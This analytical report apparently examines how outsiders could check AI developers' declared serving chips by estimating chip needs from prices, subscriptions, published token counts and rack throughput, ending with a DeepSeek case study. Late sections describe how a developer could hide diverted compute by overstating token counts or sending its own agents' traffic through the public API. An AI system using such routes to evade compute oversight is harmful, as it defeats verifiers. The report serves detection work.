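| Half of tokens on Haiku 5.5 | $1.32 | 756 trillion | 24,000 | 6,300 |
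| A further 20% negotiated discount | $1.06 | 945 trillion | 30,000 | 7,900 |

The number of tokens rises more than fivefold, and the number of chips would rise just as much if all tokens took equal chip time. If chip time instead follows price, the number of chips rises by only 39%, because caching and cheaper models reduce the price and the work together. That 39% comes entirely from the batch and negotiated discounts, which lower the customer's bill without changing the work.

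An outsider can therefore expect too few chips or too many. If the last column is right, a developer with all these discounts actually needs 7,900 chips. An outsider who divided its revenue by the standard Opus price would expect 5,700, leaving 2,200 chips unexplained even though none had been diverted. An outsider who corrected the price but assumed that every token takes the same amount of work would expect 30,000, and the developer could divert 20,000 chips without arousing suspicion.

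Chip time can't be exactly proportional to price, though. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cost the same for cached input, even though fresh input costs twice as much for Fable as for Opus. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for Opus requests of 9,000 and 900,000 tokens, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that requests with more than 272,000 input tokens are charged at 2 times the usual rate for input and 1.5 times the usual rate for output. At least one of these companies is probably basing some prices on commercial considerations rather than chip time. The safest approach is to estimate tokens and chip speed separately for each model and each kind of token, but this requires information that only the developer has.

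### Flat-rate subscriptions

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the price they pay per token falls as they use more. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company that draws on its share prospectus, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue. The other 79% came from customers who pay for what they use.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, tested how much usage a subscription can yield. It ran long coding and agent tasks on several OpenAI and Anthropic plans until it hit the weekly limits, then priced the usage at standard API rates (TechSpot, *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*, 2026). A $200-a-month ChatGPT plan yielded up to $14,000 of usage a month, and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000. The rule of thumb had been about $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*.

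The firm's analysts later put the ChatGPT figure at $12,000 and kept the Claude figure at $8,000 in a podcast recorded on July 15, 2026. 许 published a Chinese translation of the podcast as *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. OpenAI may have changed its limits in the meantime, or the analysts may have been rounding.

These figures are ceilings. SemiAnalysis picked tasks that use a great many tokens and kept going until the limits stopped it, while an ordinary subscriber might ask a few questions a day. The fraction of the API price that a subscriber effectively pays is:

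> fraction of API price = monthly fee ÷ (share of the limit used × value of the full limit)

Per token, a Claude subscriber on the $200 plan pays 2.5% of the API price when using the full limit, 25% when using a tenth of it, and the full API price when using 2.5% of it. Subscribers who use less than that pay more per token than API customers.

Suppose the developer's $1 billion came entirely from $200 Claude plans, and that usage worth $1 billion at API prices takes 5,700 chips, as in the example above. For the same revenue, serving the subscribers would take 5,700 chips if they used 2.5% of their limits on average, 22,700 if they used 10%, and 227,000 if they used 100%.

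Subscriptions can therefore account for much of the usage even at a company that earns most of its revenue from the API. If Anthropic's subscription revenue all came from $200 plans used at a tenth of their limits, those subscribers would consume slightly more than all the customers who pay by usage, assuming that customers who pay by usage are charged full API rates. Cheaper plans seem to offer about half as much usage per dollar, so subscribers' actual consumption would be lower if those on cheaper plans also used a tenth of their limits.

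Average use is hard to estimate. The developer and blogger Willison calls himself a power user in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* and puts his usage at about $1,000 a month with each company at API prices. That is an eighth of SemiAnalysis's ceiling for Claude and a fourteenth of its ceiling for ChatGPT. Others come much closer to the ceilings. One SemiAnalysis analyst described start-ups that buy several personal subscriptions on a company card and add another whenever they run out.

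SemiAnalysis also estimated how much subscribers can use each plan before it loses money. For the $200 plans, the break-even point was about 10% of the limit at Anthropic and 5.7% at OpenAI. For cheaper plans, it was about 20% and 11.4%. The analysts said they were fairly confident that average use of the $200 plans was well above break-even, which would mean that those plans lose money, but the test didn't measure average use.

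SemiAnalysis's break-even points also imply an API gross margin of 75%. Both correspond to about $800 of usage at API prices (10% of $8,000 for Claude and 5.7% of $14,000 for ChatGPT). At break-even, the $200 fee just covers the cost of serving that usage, so serving costs a quarter of the API price. In July, however, one of the firm's analysts put Anthropic's API margin at 85% or more. At 85%, the fee would cover $1,333 of usage, and the break-even points would rise to about 17% for Claude and 9.5% for ChatGPT. The case that these plans lose money is therefore weaker if the higher margin is correct.

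Developers can also change how many tokens a subscription allowance covers without changing the fee. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, it kept subscription fees and allowances the same but counted Luna usage at the lower rate. If the credits charged per token also fell by 80%, a subscriber could use five times as many Luna tokens for the same fee.

### When a price limits the cost

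Inferring serving cost directly from price, without these corrections, works best for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Sacra gives the example of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026 and that American hosting companies such as Fireworks also offer. Hosts of the same model compete mainly on price and service, so they can't charge far above cost for long. A host that stays in business presumably isn't selling below cost either, so its price is a rough ceiling on what serving the model costs.

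The ceiling on cost also sets a minimum chip speed. Suppose hosts rent chips at $2.00 an hour and sell an open-weight model at an average of $1 per million tokens. Each chip must process at least 2 million tokens an hour, or about 556 a second, to cover its rent. A developer that handles 3.5 million tokens a second with a similar model should then need no more than 6,300 chips. A declared figure of 5,000 would be plausible, but 10,000 would need another explanation.

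Subsidies can undermine this reasoning. PitchBook argues that the lowest prices on the market are below serving cost and that private credit makes up the difference. If so, a calculation based on the cheapest host's price would overstate how fast chips must be, and an honest developer would seem to have too many of them. Using a price that several independent hosts have sustained for months reduces this risk. The comparison also requires a model similar to the developer's own, and outsiders don't know the size or design of GPT-6 or Claude.

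A proprietary model's price is not a useful upper limit on its serving cost, because nobody else can run the same weights and undercut it. If Anthropic's API margin is 85%, its prices are nearly seven times its serving costs, and an outsider who treated price as cost would overestimate the number of chips by the same factor. Promotions and subscriptions can also push prices below cost.

SemiAnalysis's margin estimate also leaves the number of chips uncertain. At a margin of 85%, $1 billion of API revenue leaves $150 million for serving, enough to rent about 8,600 chips for a year at $2.00 an hour. At 80% the number is 11,400, and at 90% it is 5,700. Each percentage point changes the chip count proportionally more at higher margins, because less revenue is left for serving. These API margins are also much higher than the company-wide ones that Epoch AI estimated, which include subscriptions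 and free use.

### Falling prices

The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts the cost of a task on Luna at about 6% of what comparable performance cost a year earlier. But customers who always buy the current main model have seen little change in price. GPT-5 costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Sol, which ChatGPT offers as "GPT-6", costs $2 and $10. The prices customers pay therefore depend on whether they use cheaper models for their old tasks or buy better ones.

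OpenAI launched Luna at $1 for input and $6 for output, according to the company's announcement as quoted by Willison (2026). On July 30, 2026, three weeks after the release, OpenAI cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%.

A price cut like this can have three causes: serving became cheaper, the developer accepted a lower margin, or it chose to sell below cost. Each implies a different number of chips. Suppose a developer cuts its price by 80% and sells five times as many tokens, so that revenue stays at $1 billion a year. The table assumes rent of $2.00 an hour.

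| Reason for the cut | Margin before and after | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving became five times cheaper | 85%, then 85% | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| The developer accepted a lower margin | 85%, then 25% | 8,600 | 42,800 |
| The developer sold below cost | 75%, then −25% | 14,300 | 71,300 |

Customers see the same new price in each case. In this example, a ten-point difference in the starting margin determines whether the price cut leaves a profit or a loss. SemiAnalysis's July estimate differs by that amount from the margin implied by its break-even points.

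OpenAI attributed its price cut to efficiency. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive model in the same family, had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. It also reported that Sol's experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if the two gains multiply and apply fully to Luna, serving costs would fall by only about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. OpenAI mentioned other improvements without giving figures, such as better routing of requests, and these may explain some of the difference. Competition may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

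Serving can also become cheaper without a price cut. OpenAI left Sol's standard price unchanged that day and offered a fast mode at double the price. If Sol's serving cost fell, OpenAI kept the saving as margin and needed fewer chips for each dollar of Sol revenue, but an outsider could not have seen this from the price list alone.

At Anthropic, prices fell while some of its computing became more expensive. Sacra reports that the company estimated price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. In the third quarter it also relied on the costly short-term compute that Rijo describes. SemiAnalysis estimated that Elon Musk's xAI charged Anthropic three to four times the market rate for computing capacity. Anthropic has since cut prices again, from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.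 A lower token price therefore doesn't show that the developer now pays less for a chip-hour or needs fewer chips.

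## Published token counts and the chips needed to process them

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published counts of the tokens they process. An outsider can use such a count to estimate the number of chips needed without relying on prices or revenue, but must know what the count covers and how fast the chips process tokens.

Google publishes two token counts. Its all-product total covers every service in which it runs a model, including search summaries and the Gemini chatbot. Interconnects (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports that this total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 to more than 480 trillion a year later. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives a total of 1,300 trillion for October 2025. By May 2026 Google was reporting 1.2 billion tokens a second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That rate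 equals about 3,200 trillion tokens a month.

Google's API count is narrower. The *Q4 earnings call* describes it as the tokens Google's own models process "via direct API use by our customers". Pichai (2026) put it at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the latest figure, from October 28, is nearly 32 billion a minute, up from 7 billion a year earlier.

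OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. Commentators have since quoted 15 billion. Neither figure includes ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day in total, which Interconnects converts to roughly 4 trillion tokens a month.

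Microsoft's token counts cover the models it rents out through its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. It reported more than 100 trillion tokens for January to March 2025, half of them in March. VectorShift gives over 500 trillion for the fiscal year to June 2025 for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on these models. If usage grew every quarter, the first three quarters came to less than 300 trillion, so the last must have exceeded 200 trillion, double the quarter before. Such growth is possible at the pace of early 2025, though the two figures may also cover different services. More recently, Microsoft has talked about credits, the units in which it bills some AI features. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026, but an outsider can't convert that into tokens.

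The table converts the counts to tokens per second.

| Count | Date | As published | Tokens per second | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 1.2 billion a second | 1.2 billion | Google's own products and the API, probably input and output |
| Google, API | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 530 million | Customers' direct use of Google's own models |
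| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 100 million | API only, without ChatGPT |
| Microsoft Foundry | Year to June 2025 | over 500 trillion a year | 16 million | Models rented through Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI, everything | February 2024 | 100 billion words a day | 1.5 million | Output only |

### Why the totals don't compare

PYMNTS reported OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute alongside Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month, but OpenAI's figure covers only its API, while Google's covers all its products. Google's total is about 30 billion a minute, five times OpenAI's. Google's API count for that quarter was 7 billion a minute, so the two companies were nearly level on the most similar figures available.

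Even the two API counts differ in scope. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the tokens presumably go into Microsoft's count, not OpenAI's. Google's count excludes Claude and other outside models that Google hosts, some of which run on Google's chips. An outsider who compared this count with Google's fleet would therefore miss part of the work the fleet does for customers.

Which kinds of token a company counts matters more than which products it includes. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens adds 9,000 to a count of all tokens and 1,000 to a count of output tokens. If the customer attaches a large body of code and the input grows to 128,000 tokens, the request adds 129,000 to the first count and still adds 1,000 to the second. In his remarks, Pichai gave one number and did not split it into fresh input, cached input, output and hidden reasoning. Epoch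 AI thinks Google's all-product total very likely includes both input and output.

Counting cached input can greatly inflate a token count. Suppose an agent works through 50 steps, adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each one, and sends the whole history back to the model every time. The model receives 2.55 million input tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. A company that counts cached tokens would report about 25 times as much input as one that doesn't.

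A published token count understates the chips needed if the company leaves out hidden reasoning. Many models now write long reasoning before they answer, and the customer may never see it. Interconnects describes answers growing from hundreds of tokens to sometimes tens of thousands as a result. A count of visible text would then miss most of the tokens generated.

Google's headline token count is useful for estimating chips because it mostly reflects computing effort, according to The Decoder, which criticises it for not reflecting real usage or practical value. A count of users or searches would be less useful. Interconnects suspects, for example, that Google generates a search summary once and shows it to thousands of people. If so, the number of people who read summaries would be a poor guide to the computing needed to produce them.

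A company's token count overstates the work done for outside users if it includes use by its own staff. One OpenAI employee uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

Finally, the counts go out of date within months. Google's API count rose 40% in the latest quarter, so an outsider who compared the September figure with a declaration for the end of December could miss growth of about that size. The all-product total is even older. The API made up about 24% of that total in October 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. If that share has held, the total is now around 2.3 billion tokens a second, nearly double the last published figure.

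### How a rack of chips reads and writes

The most thorough public attempt to convert token counts into chip counts is Epoch AI's, from May 2026. Epoch estimated how many output tokens per second the newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts.

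The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Each rack holds 72 of them, wired together to work as one machine. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. Together they contain 3.4 million chips and provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI considers three sizes of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The short request has 8,000 tokens of input, a little above the average of about 6,000 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The medium request has 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and the long one has 128,000, which represents extended coding sessions.

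To process a request, a rack has to do arithmetic and it has to move data between its memory and its processors. It can do both at once, so Epoch AI takes the time for each stage to be whichever is longer:

> time for a stage = the larger of arithmetic time and data-movement time

In the reading stage (prefilling), the rack processes all the input tokens in parallel. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition for every active weight, plus the work of attention, in which the model relates that token to the text before it. If B is the number of requests the rack handles together, known as the batch size, then:

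> arithmetic time = input tokens × B × (weight operations per token ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations per token ÷ 8-bit speed)
>
> weight operations per token = 2 × active weights
>
> attention operations per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

Keys and values are the lists of numbers the model stores about each token, heads are the parallel comparisons within a layer, and context length is the amount of text so far. The two speeds differ because calculations with the weights can use lower-precision numbers than attention can.

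With 32 billion active weights, each token takes 64 billion weight operations, and 8,000 tokens take 512 trillion. A GB200 rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, so these take about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to roughly 1 millisecond per request. Meanwhile, the rack has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. At half a byte each, they occupy 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.9 milliseconds to transfer at 576 terabytes a second. The rack makes this transfer once for the whole batch, so with a few hundred requests, the arithmetic takes hundreds of milliseconds while the transfer still takes about one. Arithmetic speed therefore limits how many requests the rack can process.

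Writing the answer (decoding) is different because the model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the last. For every token the rack must read all the weights again. It must also read the stored keys and values for each request, which amount to about 280 megabytes for a short one. Over 1,000 output tokens:

> data-movement time ≈ 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B

The arithmetic for the same 1,000 tokens takes less time than this, so memory bandwidth sets the pace instead.

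Batching spreads the 868 milliseconds over many customers. With 100 requests in the batch, each one bears 8.7 milliseconds of weight loading, and with 800 it bears about 1.1. Racks also make use of the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during writing by starting to read the next batch of prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. Epoch AI combines the two stages into one cycle:

> cycle time ≈ the larger of 1.5 ms × B and 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B
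>
> output tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ cycle time

These formulas give about 109,000 output tokens per second for a batch of 100 requests, 374,000 for 400 and 667,000 for 869. Beyond 869 requests, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement, so a bigger batch makes users wait longer without increasing output per second. The same rack can therefore produce six times as many tokens when it is busy as when it is fairly quiet. An outsider who knows the traffic but not the batch size could misestimate the number of chips by that factor.

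(There is a small inconsistency here. Epoch AI first puts the arithmetic for writing at 0.3 milliseconds per request, then uses 0.5 in the combined formula. The lower value would raise the ceiling from 667,000 to about 770,000. Its final results come from a more detailed calculation, so this may not affect them.)

Attention requires more computation per token as the text gets longer, so total attention computation grows faster than the length of the text. At 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic already becomes the bottleneck at 130 requests.

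Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, which most large providers probably use. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. When the predictions are right, the rack loads the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. This can triple the speed of generating output at a given batch size, but it doesn't speed up processing input, so the overall gain is closer to 1.6 to 2 times.

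### Calibration against benchmark runs

Real racks run well below their rated speeds because they lose time passing data between chips and scheduling work, and because their software is imperfect. Epoch AI therefore compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of speed tests. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design, on various Nvidia chips.

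The uncorrected formulas overestimated speed by a factor of five on average. Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to bring the predictions as close as possible to the typical run:

| Correction | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Share of rated arithmetic speed achieved | 65% |
| Share of rated memory bandwidth achieved | 30% |
| Fixed delay per output token | 5 milliseconds |

The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected for memory alone, but it also accounts for the time chips spend communicating with each other, which the formulas don't model separately. With the corrections, a GB200 rack handling short requests produces 400,000 output tokens a second instead of 640,000.

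That is a much smaller reduction than a factor of five. Epoch AI explains that the formulas err less at high speeds. The fastest Kimi runs in the collection also used substantially fewer chips than a full 72-chip rack, so the headline figure extrapolates beyond the data. A benchmark sends the machine a steady stream of uniform requests, but customers don't, so I expect a live service to do worse, if anything.

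Scaled up to all 48,000 racks, the model gives 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for long ones. That is about 5,900 a second per chip for short requests and 150 for long ones. The invented developer from earlier processes 3.5 million tokens a second and declares 5,000 chips. If all its tokens were output, it would need about 600 of these chips for short requests and 24,000 for long ones, so whether 5,000 are enough depends on the length of the requests.

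### Google's traffic in chips

Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second can now go through the model. At the short setting, one token in nine is output, so Google would be writing about 133 million tokens a second. That is 0.67% of the 20 billion that the 3.4 million chips could produce, or about 23,000 chips:

> chips = (total tokens per second × output share ÷ output capacity) × 3.4 million

The same steps for the other settings give the following.

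| Request (input : output) | Capacity in output tokens per second | Capacity in total tokens per second | Google's output tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 : 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 133 million | 23,000 |
| 25,000 : 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 46 million | 26,000 |
| 128,000 : 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 9 million | 63,000 |

Capacity in output tokens falls fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, but capacity in total tokens falls only about threefold. This is because most of the rack's work in the long setting is processing input, which the total includes. An outsider who doesn't know how long the requests are can therefore estimate the chips needed to within a factor of three from a total count, but only to within a factor of forty from an output count.

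This makes it important to know which kind of count a company has published. If Google's 1.2 billion tokens were all output, processing them would take 204,000 chips at the short setting and 8.2 million at the long one, more than twice as many as the model contains.

The three settings behind the threefold range all have at least eight input tokens for every output token, so they don't cover a service whose models reason at length about short questions. Epoch AI also treats each request as a single exchange with nothing cached. In the simple formula, taking 80% of a short prompt from the cache cuts the arithmetic time per request from 1.5 milliseconds to about 0.7, so a rack could handle up to twice as many requests.

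Processing the 32 billion tokens a minute in Google's latest API count would take about 10,000 chips for short requests and 28,000 for long ones. All these numbers are for a hypothetical case in which Google runs a trillion-weight model on Nvidia's racks. Google actually relies heavily on its own TPU chips, and 63,000 Nvidia chips would be a small addition to Google DeepMind's capacity.

### A floor, not an estimate

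For OpenAI, the estimate from token counts can be checked against the company's accounts. Its API count of 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 would require between 1,900 and 5,300 of the modelled GB200 chips. If a GB200 does 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, it counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which puts the total at 5,000 to 13,000 H100-equivalents. Yet Sevilla and colleagues' cost figures imply that OpenAI used an average of about 500,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users in 2025.

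Most of that fleet presumably served ChatGPT, which the API count excludes. Even if the API used only a tenth of the fleet, the accounts would imply 50,000 H100-equivalents, four to ten times the estimate from tokens. The two estimates would match only if the API used between 1% and 3% of OpenAI's serving chips, which is hard to believe for a major product.

The same pattern holds across the whole industry. The technology newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI concludes that the chips it modelled could handle this traffic at the short and medium settings, and also at the long setting if 128 of every 129 tokens are input. The traffic would need between 94,000 and 264,000 chips, which is at most 8% of the 3.4 million modelled. Those 3.4 million are less than half of the world's supply.

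Some of the other 92% of chips train models or do declared research. The rest of the difference probably comes from the calculation's favourable assumptions of new chips, full batches and a fairly small AI model, so the gap is not enough to conclude that the chips are being used for secret work. The calculation is best read as the minimum number of chips a developer needs. A declaration below that minimum would be odd, but to catch diversion a verifier needs to know the maximum that honest serving could require, which depends on everything the calculation leaves out.

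The size of the developer's model is probably the largest unknown. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost and that OpenAI keeps a gross margin of 50%. On those guesses, an output token from GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve as one from Kimi K2.6. If OpenAI's API margin were instead 75%, as SemiAnalysis's break-even points imply, the ratio would be 1.9. Google's tokens may cost less to serve than Kimi's, because search summaries probably come from much smaller models.

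Promising faster output also requires more chips, because it forces smaller batches. Epoch AI assumes that customers will accept 35 tokens a second, about what it saw from Kimi and GPT-5.5 in spot checks. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the normal speed on GPT-5.6 Sol, and consistent speed even at peak demand. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" tier for GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, gives the tier's speed as 300 tokens a second, up to eight times the standard rate, at six times the price. If price is proportional to chip time, an Ultrafast token uses six times as much chip time as a standard one.

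The model also ignores peak demand, because it assumes every rack is full around the clock. How much spare capacity is normal depends on the state of the market. Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow about 3.4 times a year, against roughly tenfold growth in tokens (nearer sevenfold for the year to May 2026, judging by Google's own totals). Pichai told investors in July that Google remained short of supply, and Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at busy times. When chips are this scarce, a developer that limits its customers' usage while declaring a large reserve of idle serving chips should have to explain why.

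Epoch AI's formulas describe a model that reads and writes text, so they hardly fit images and video. Google's all-product total includes every kind of media, as Interconnects notes, and Pichai reported a 40% rise since May in the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day. A video token may take a very different amount of computation than a text token, and the published total doesn't show how many of its tokens are video.

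Just two of these corrections make the highest estimate about twenty times the lowest. Multiplying Google's 23,000 chips by 3.75 for a larger model and by 2 for a peak at twice the average traffic gives about 170,000. The same corrections raise the long setting's 63,000 to about 470,000. On this evidence, a verifier could not object to a declaration of 400,000 serving chips, even if the true need were 50,000.

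### Whether the meters are accurate

All of this assumes the token count is accurate. Providers have some reason to inflate it, because most API customers pay by the token and can't easily check the bill. A model can produce the same word as one token or several, and the customer mainly cares about the text. A provider could therefore report a longer split than the model used and charge for the extra tokens.

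*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a statistical audit to detect providers that misreport token counts. A trusted outsider sends the provider queries one at a time, updating a score after each that measures the evidence of misreporting. The test uses martingales, which model a gambler's winnings in a fair game. In tests of this kind, the score usually starts at 1 and does not rise on average if the provider is honest, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the provider is dishonest, the score tends to grow. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the score is high enough, without fixing the number of queries in advance.

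The paper proves that its audit always catches misreporting eventually, whatever pattern the provider follows. In experiments with open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the audit caught misreporting after fewer than about 70 outputs, while the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider stayed below 5%. It needs few enough outputs to run on every major API. Hidden reasoning looks harder to audit, since the customer pays for text that the provider never shows.

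A developer that wanted to conceal diversion would have an incentive to overstate its token count, just as one that wanted to overcharge would, because a higher count makes it appear to need more chips. If the invented developer served customers with 4,000 of its 5,000 declared chips, it would have to overstate its tokens by 25% to account for the other 1,000. Overstating them on customers' bills would expose it to the audit and probably to complaints.

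The provider could, however, publish a false total without changing the bills. Artola Velasco and colleagues test whether a provider reports individual outputs correctly, but this doesn't show how many outputs it produced for other customers. To verify the total, an auditor would have to add up usage across all accounts.

The developer could also send its own agents' requests through the public API and count them as customer traffic. The metered total would still be accurate, but it would include the undeclared work. Those tokens would bring in no outside revenue, so they would lower the realised price, but they could easily look like free use or heavily discounted sales.

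## A case with tokens, prices and chips all published: DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, published at the start of March 2025, gives the tokens, prices and number of chips for the service that ran its two main models, V3 and R1. V3 is a general chat model, and R1 reasons at length before it answers. The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on February 27, Beijing time. A reader can therefore estimate the number of chips as an outsider would, then compare the estimate with the published number.

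The service ran on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, or 1,814 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

> 1,814 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

Users sent 608 billion input tokens that day, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and the models generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek priced all these tokens at R1's rates.

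| Kind of token | Number | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the $73 difference presumably comes from rounding the token counts. DeepSeek reports a "cost profit margin" (profit divided by cost) of 545%, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%.

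### Estimating the chips from revenue

An outsider who knew only the $562,027 and assumed a 50% gross margin would calculate:

> $562,027 × 0.5 ÷ ($2 × 24) ≈ 5,850 chips

That is 3.2 times the real number. A margin of 30%, about what Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, gives 8,200 chips, or 4.5 times the real number. The whole error comes from the margin, because the outsider and DeepSeek both use $2 an hour. At $1.30 an hour, the 50% margin would give 9,000 chips.

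If DeepSeek had declared 5,850 serving chips, this outsider would have found no gap, even if DeepSeek had used 4,000 of them for something else.

R1's weights were public, so other companies could host it and undercut DeepSeek. Even so, the list price was about 6.5 times its serving cost. R1 was only weeks old, and competition may not have had time to lower the price. The price of a new open-weight model can therefore be a very loose upper bound on its serving cost.

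### Actual revenue, and two errors that cancel

DeepSeek says its actual revenue that day was "substantially lower" than $562,027 because V3 cost much less than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got automatic discounts at night. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a speed test of V3, implies that V3's output price was about $1 per million tokens, less than half of R1's. DeepSeek didn't publish how many tokens were from V3, free or discounted, so an outsider can't work out the actual revenue from the list prices.

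Later reporting suggests that DeepSeek earned far less than its list prices implied. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at $70.7 million, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025. DeepSeek therefore earned about $7 million in 2025, or $19,400 a day. The February traffic, billed at list prices, would have brought in $205 million over a year.

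If revenue on the February day was close to $19,400, an outsider who knew that figure and assumed a 50% margin would expect about 200 chips. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,814 chips would then seem to have been diverted to other uses, although DeepSeek was using all of them to serve users. Applying the same margin to list-price revenue would instead give about three times the actual number of chips.

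A guess between those extremes can give the right answer by accident. Suppose an outsider guesses that DeepSeek collected 31% of the list-price total, or $174,000, and again assumes a margin of 50%. The formula then gives 1,814 chips. But if DeepSeek earned $19,400, the revenue guess was nine times the true figure, and the true margin, counting the cost of free users, was about −350%. Agreement between the implied and declared numbers is therefore weak evidence that the declaration is true, unless the outsider has checked the revenue and the margin separately.

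### Estimating the chips from tokens

An outsider who knows only the token counts could take the chip speed from LMSYS, a group that develops open-source software for running models. It tested V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each. Like DeepSeek, it used separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers. A server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. At those speeds, the fresh input and the output from DeepSeek's day would take:

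> reading: 266 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 52,300 ≈ 59 servers
>
> writing: 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 22,300 ≈ 87 servers

Together that is about 1,170 chips, 36% too few. The test conditions were easier than real service. LMSYS used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's models averaged 4,989 tokens of stored text behind each output token. DeepSeek's service also wrote 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, compared with about 10 in the test, and the higher speed requires smaller batches. LMSYS arranged the parts of the model across its chips to suit the test data, and it warns that real traffic may vary more.

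The speeds DeepSeek measured in its own tests give a similar result, about 1,230 chips. In those tests, its servers processed fresh input roughly twice as fast as in live service.

The estimate also depends on when the outsider makes it. LMSYS published its results in May 2025 and believed its system was the first open-source one to approach DeepSeek's speed at large scale. The simpler set-up it used for comparison was up to 3.3 times slower at reading and 5.2 times slower at writing. An outsider relying on such a set-up in March would have expected up to 5,200 chips. SemiAnalysis now tracks how the speed of new models improves from the day of their release, and reports that engineers spent thousands of hours tuning the software for DeepSeek's V4.

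The table adds two estimates that use the invented developer's speed of 1,000 tokens per second per chip.

| Speed assumed | Tokens counted | Chips | Compared with 1,814 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, fast set-up | Fresh input and output | 1,170 | 36% too few |
| DeepSeek's own tests | Fresh input and output | 1,230 | 32% too few |
| LMSYS, fast set-up | All input and output | 1,770 | 2% too few |
| LMSYS, simpler set-up | Fresh input and output | up to 5,200 | up to 2.9 times |
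| 1,000 tokens per second per chip | All input and output | 8,980 | 5 times |
| 1,000 tokens per second per chip | Output only | 1,940 | 7% too many |

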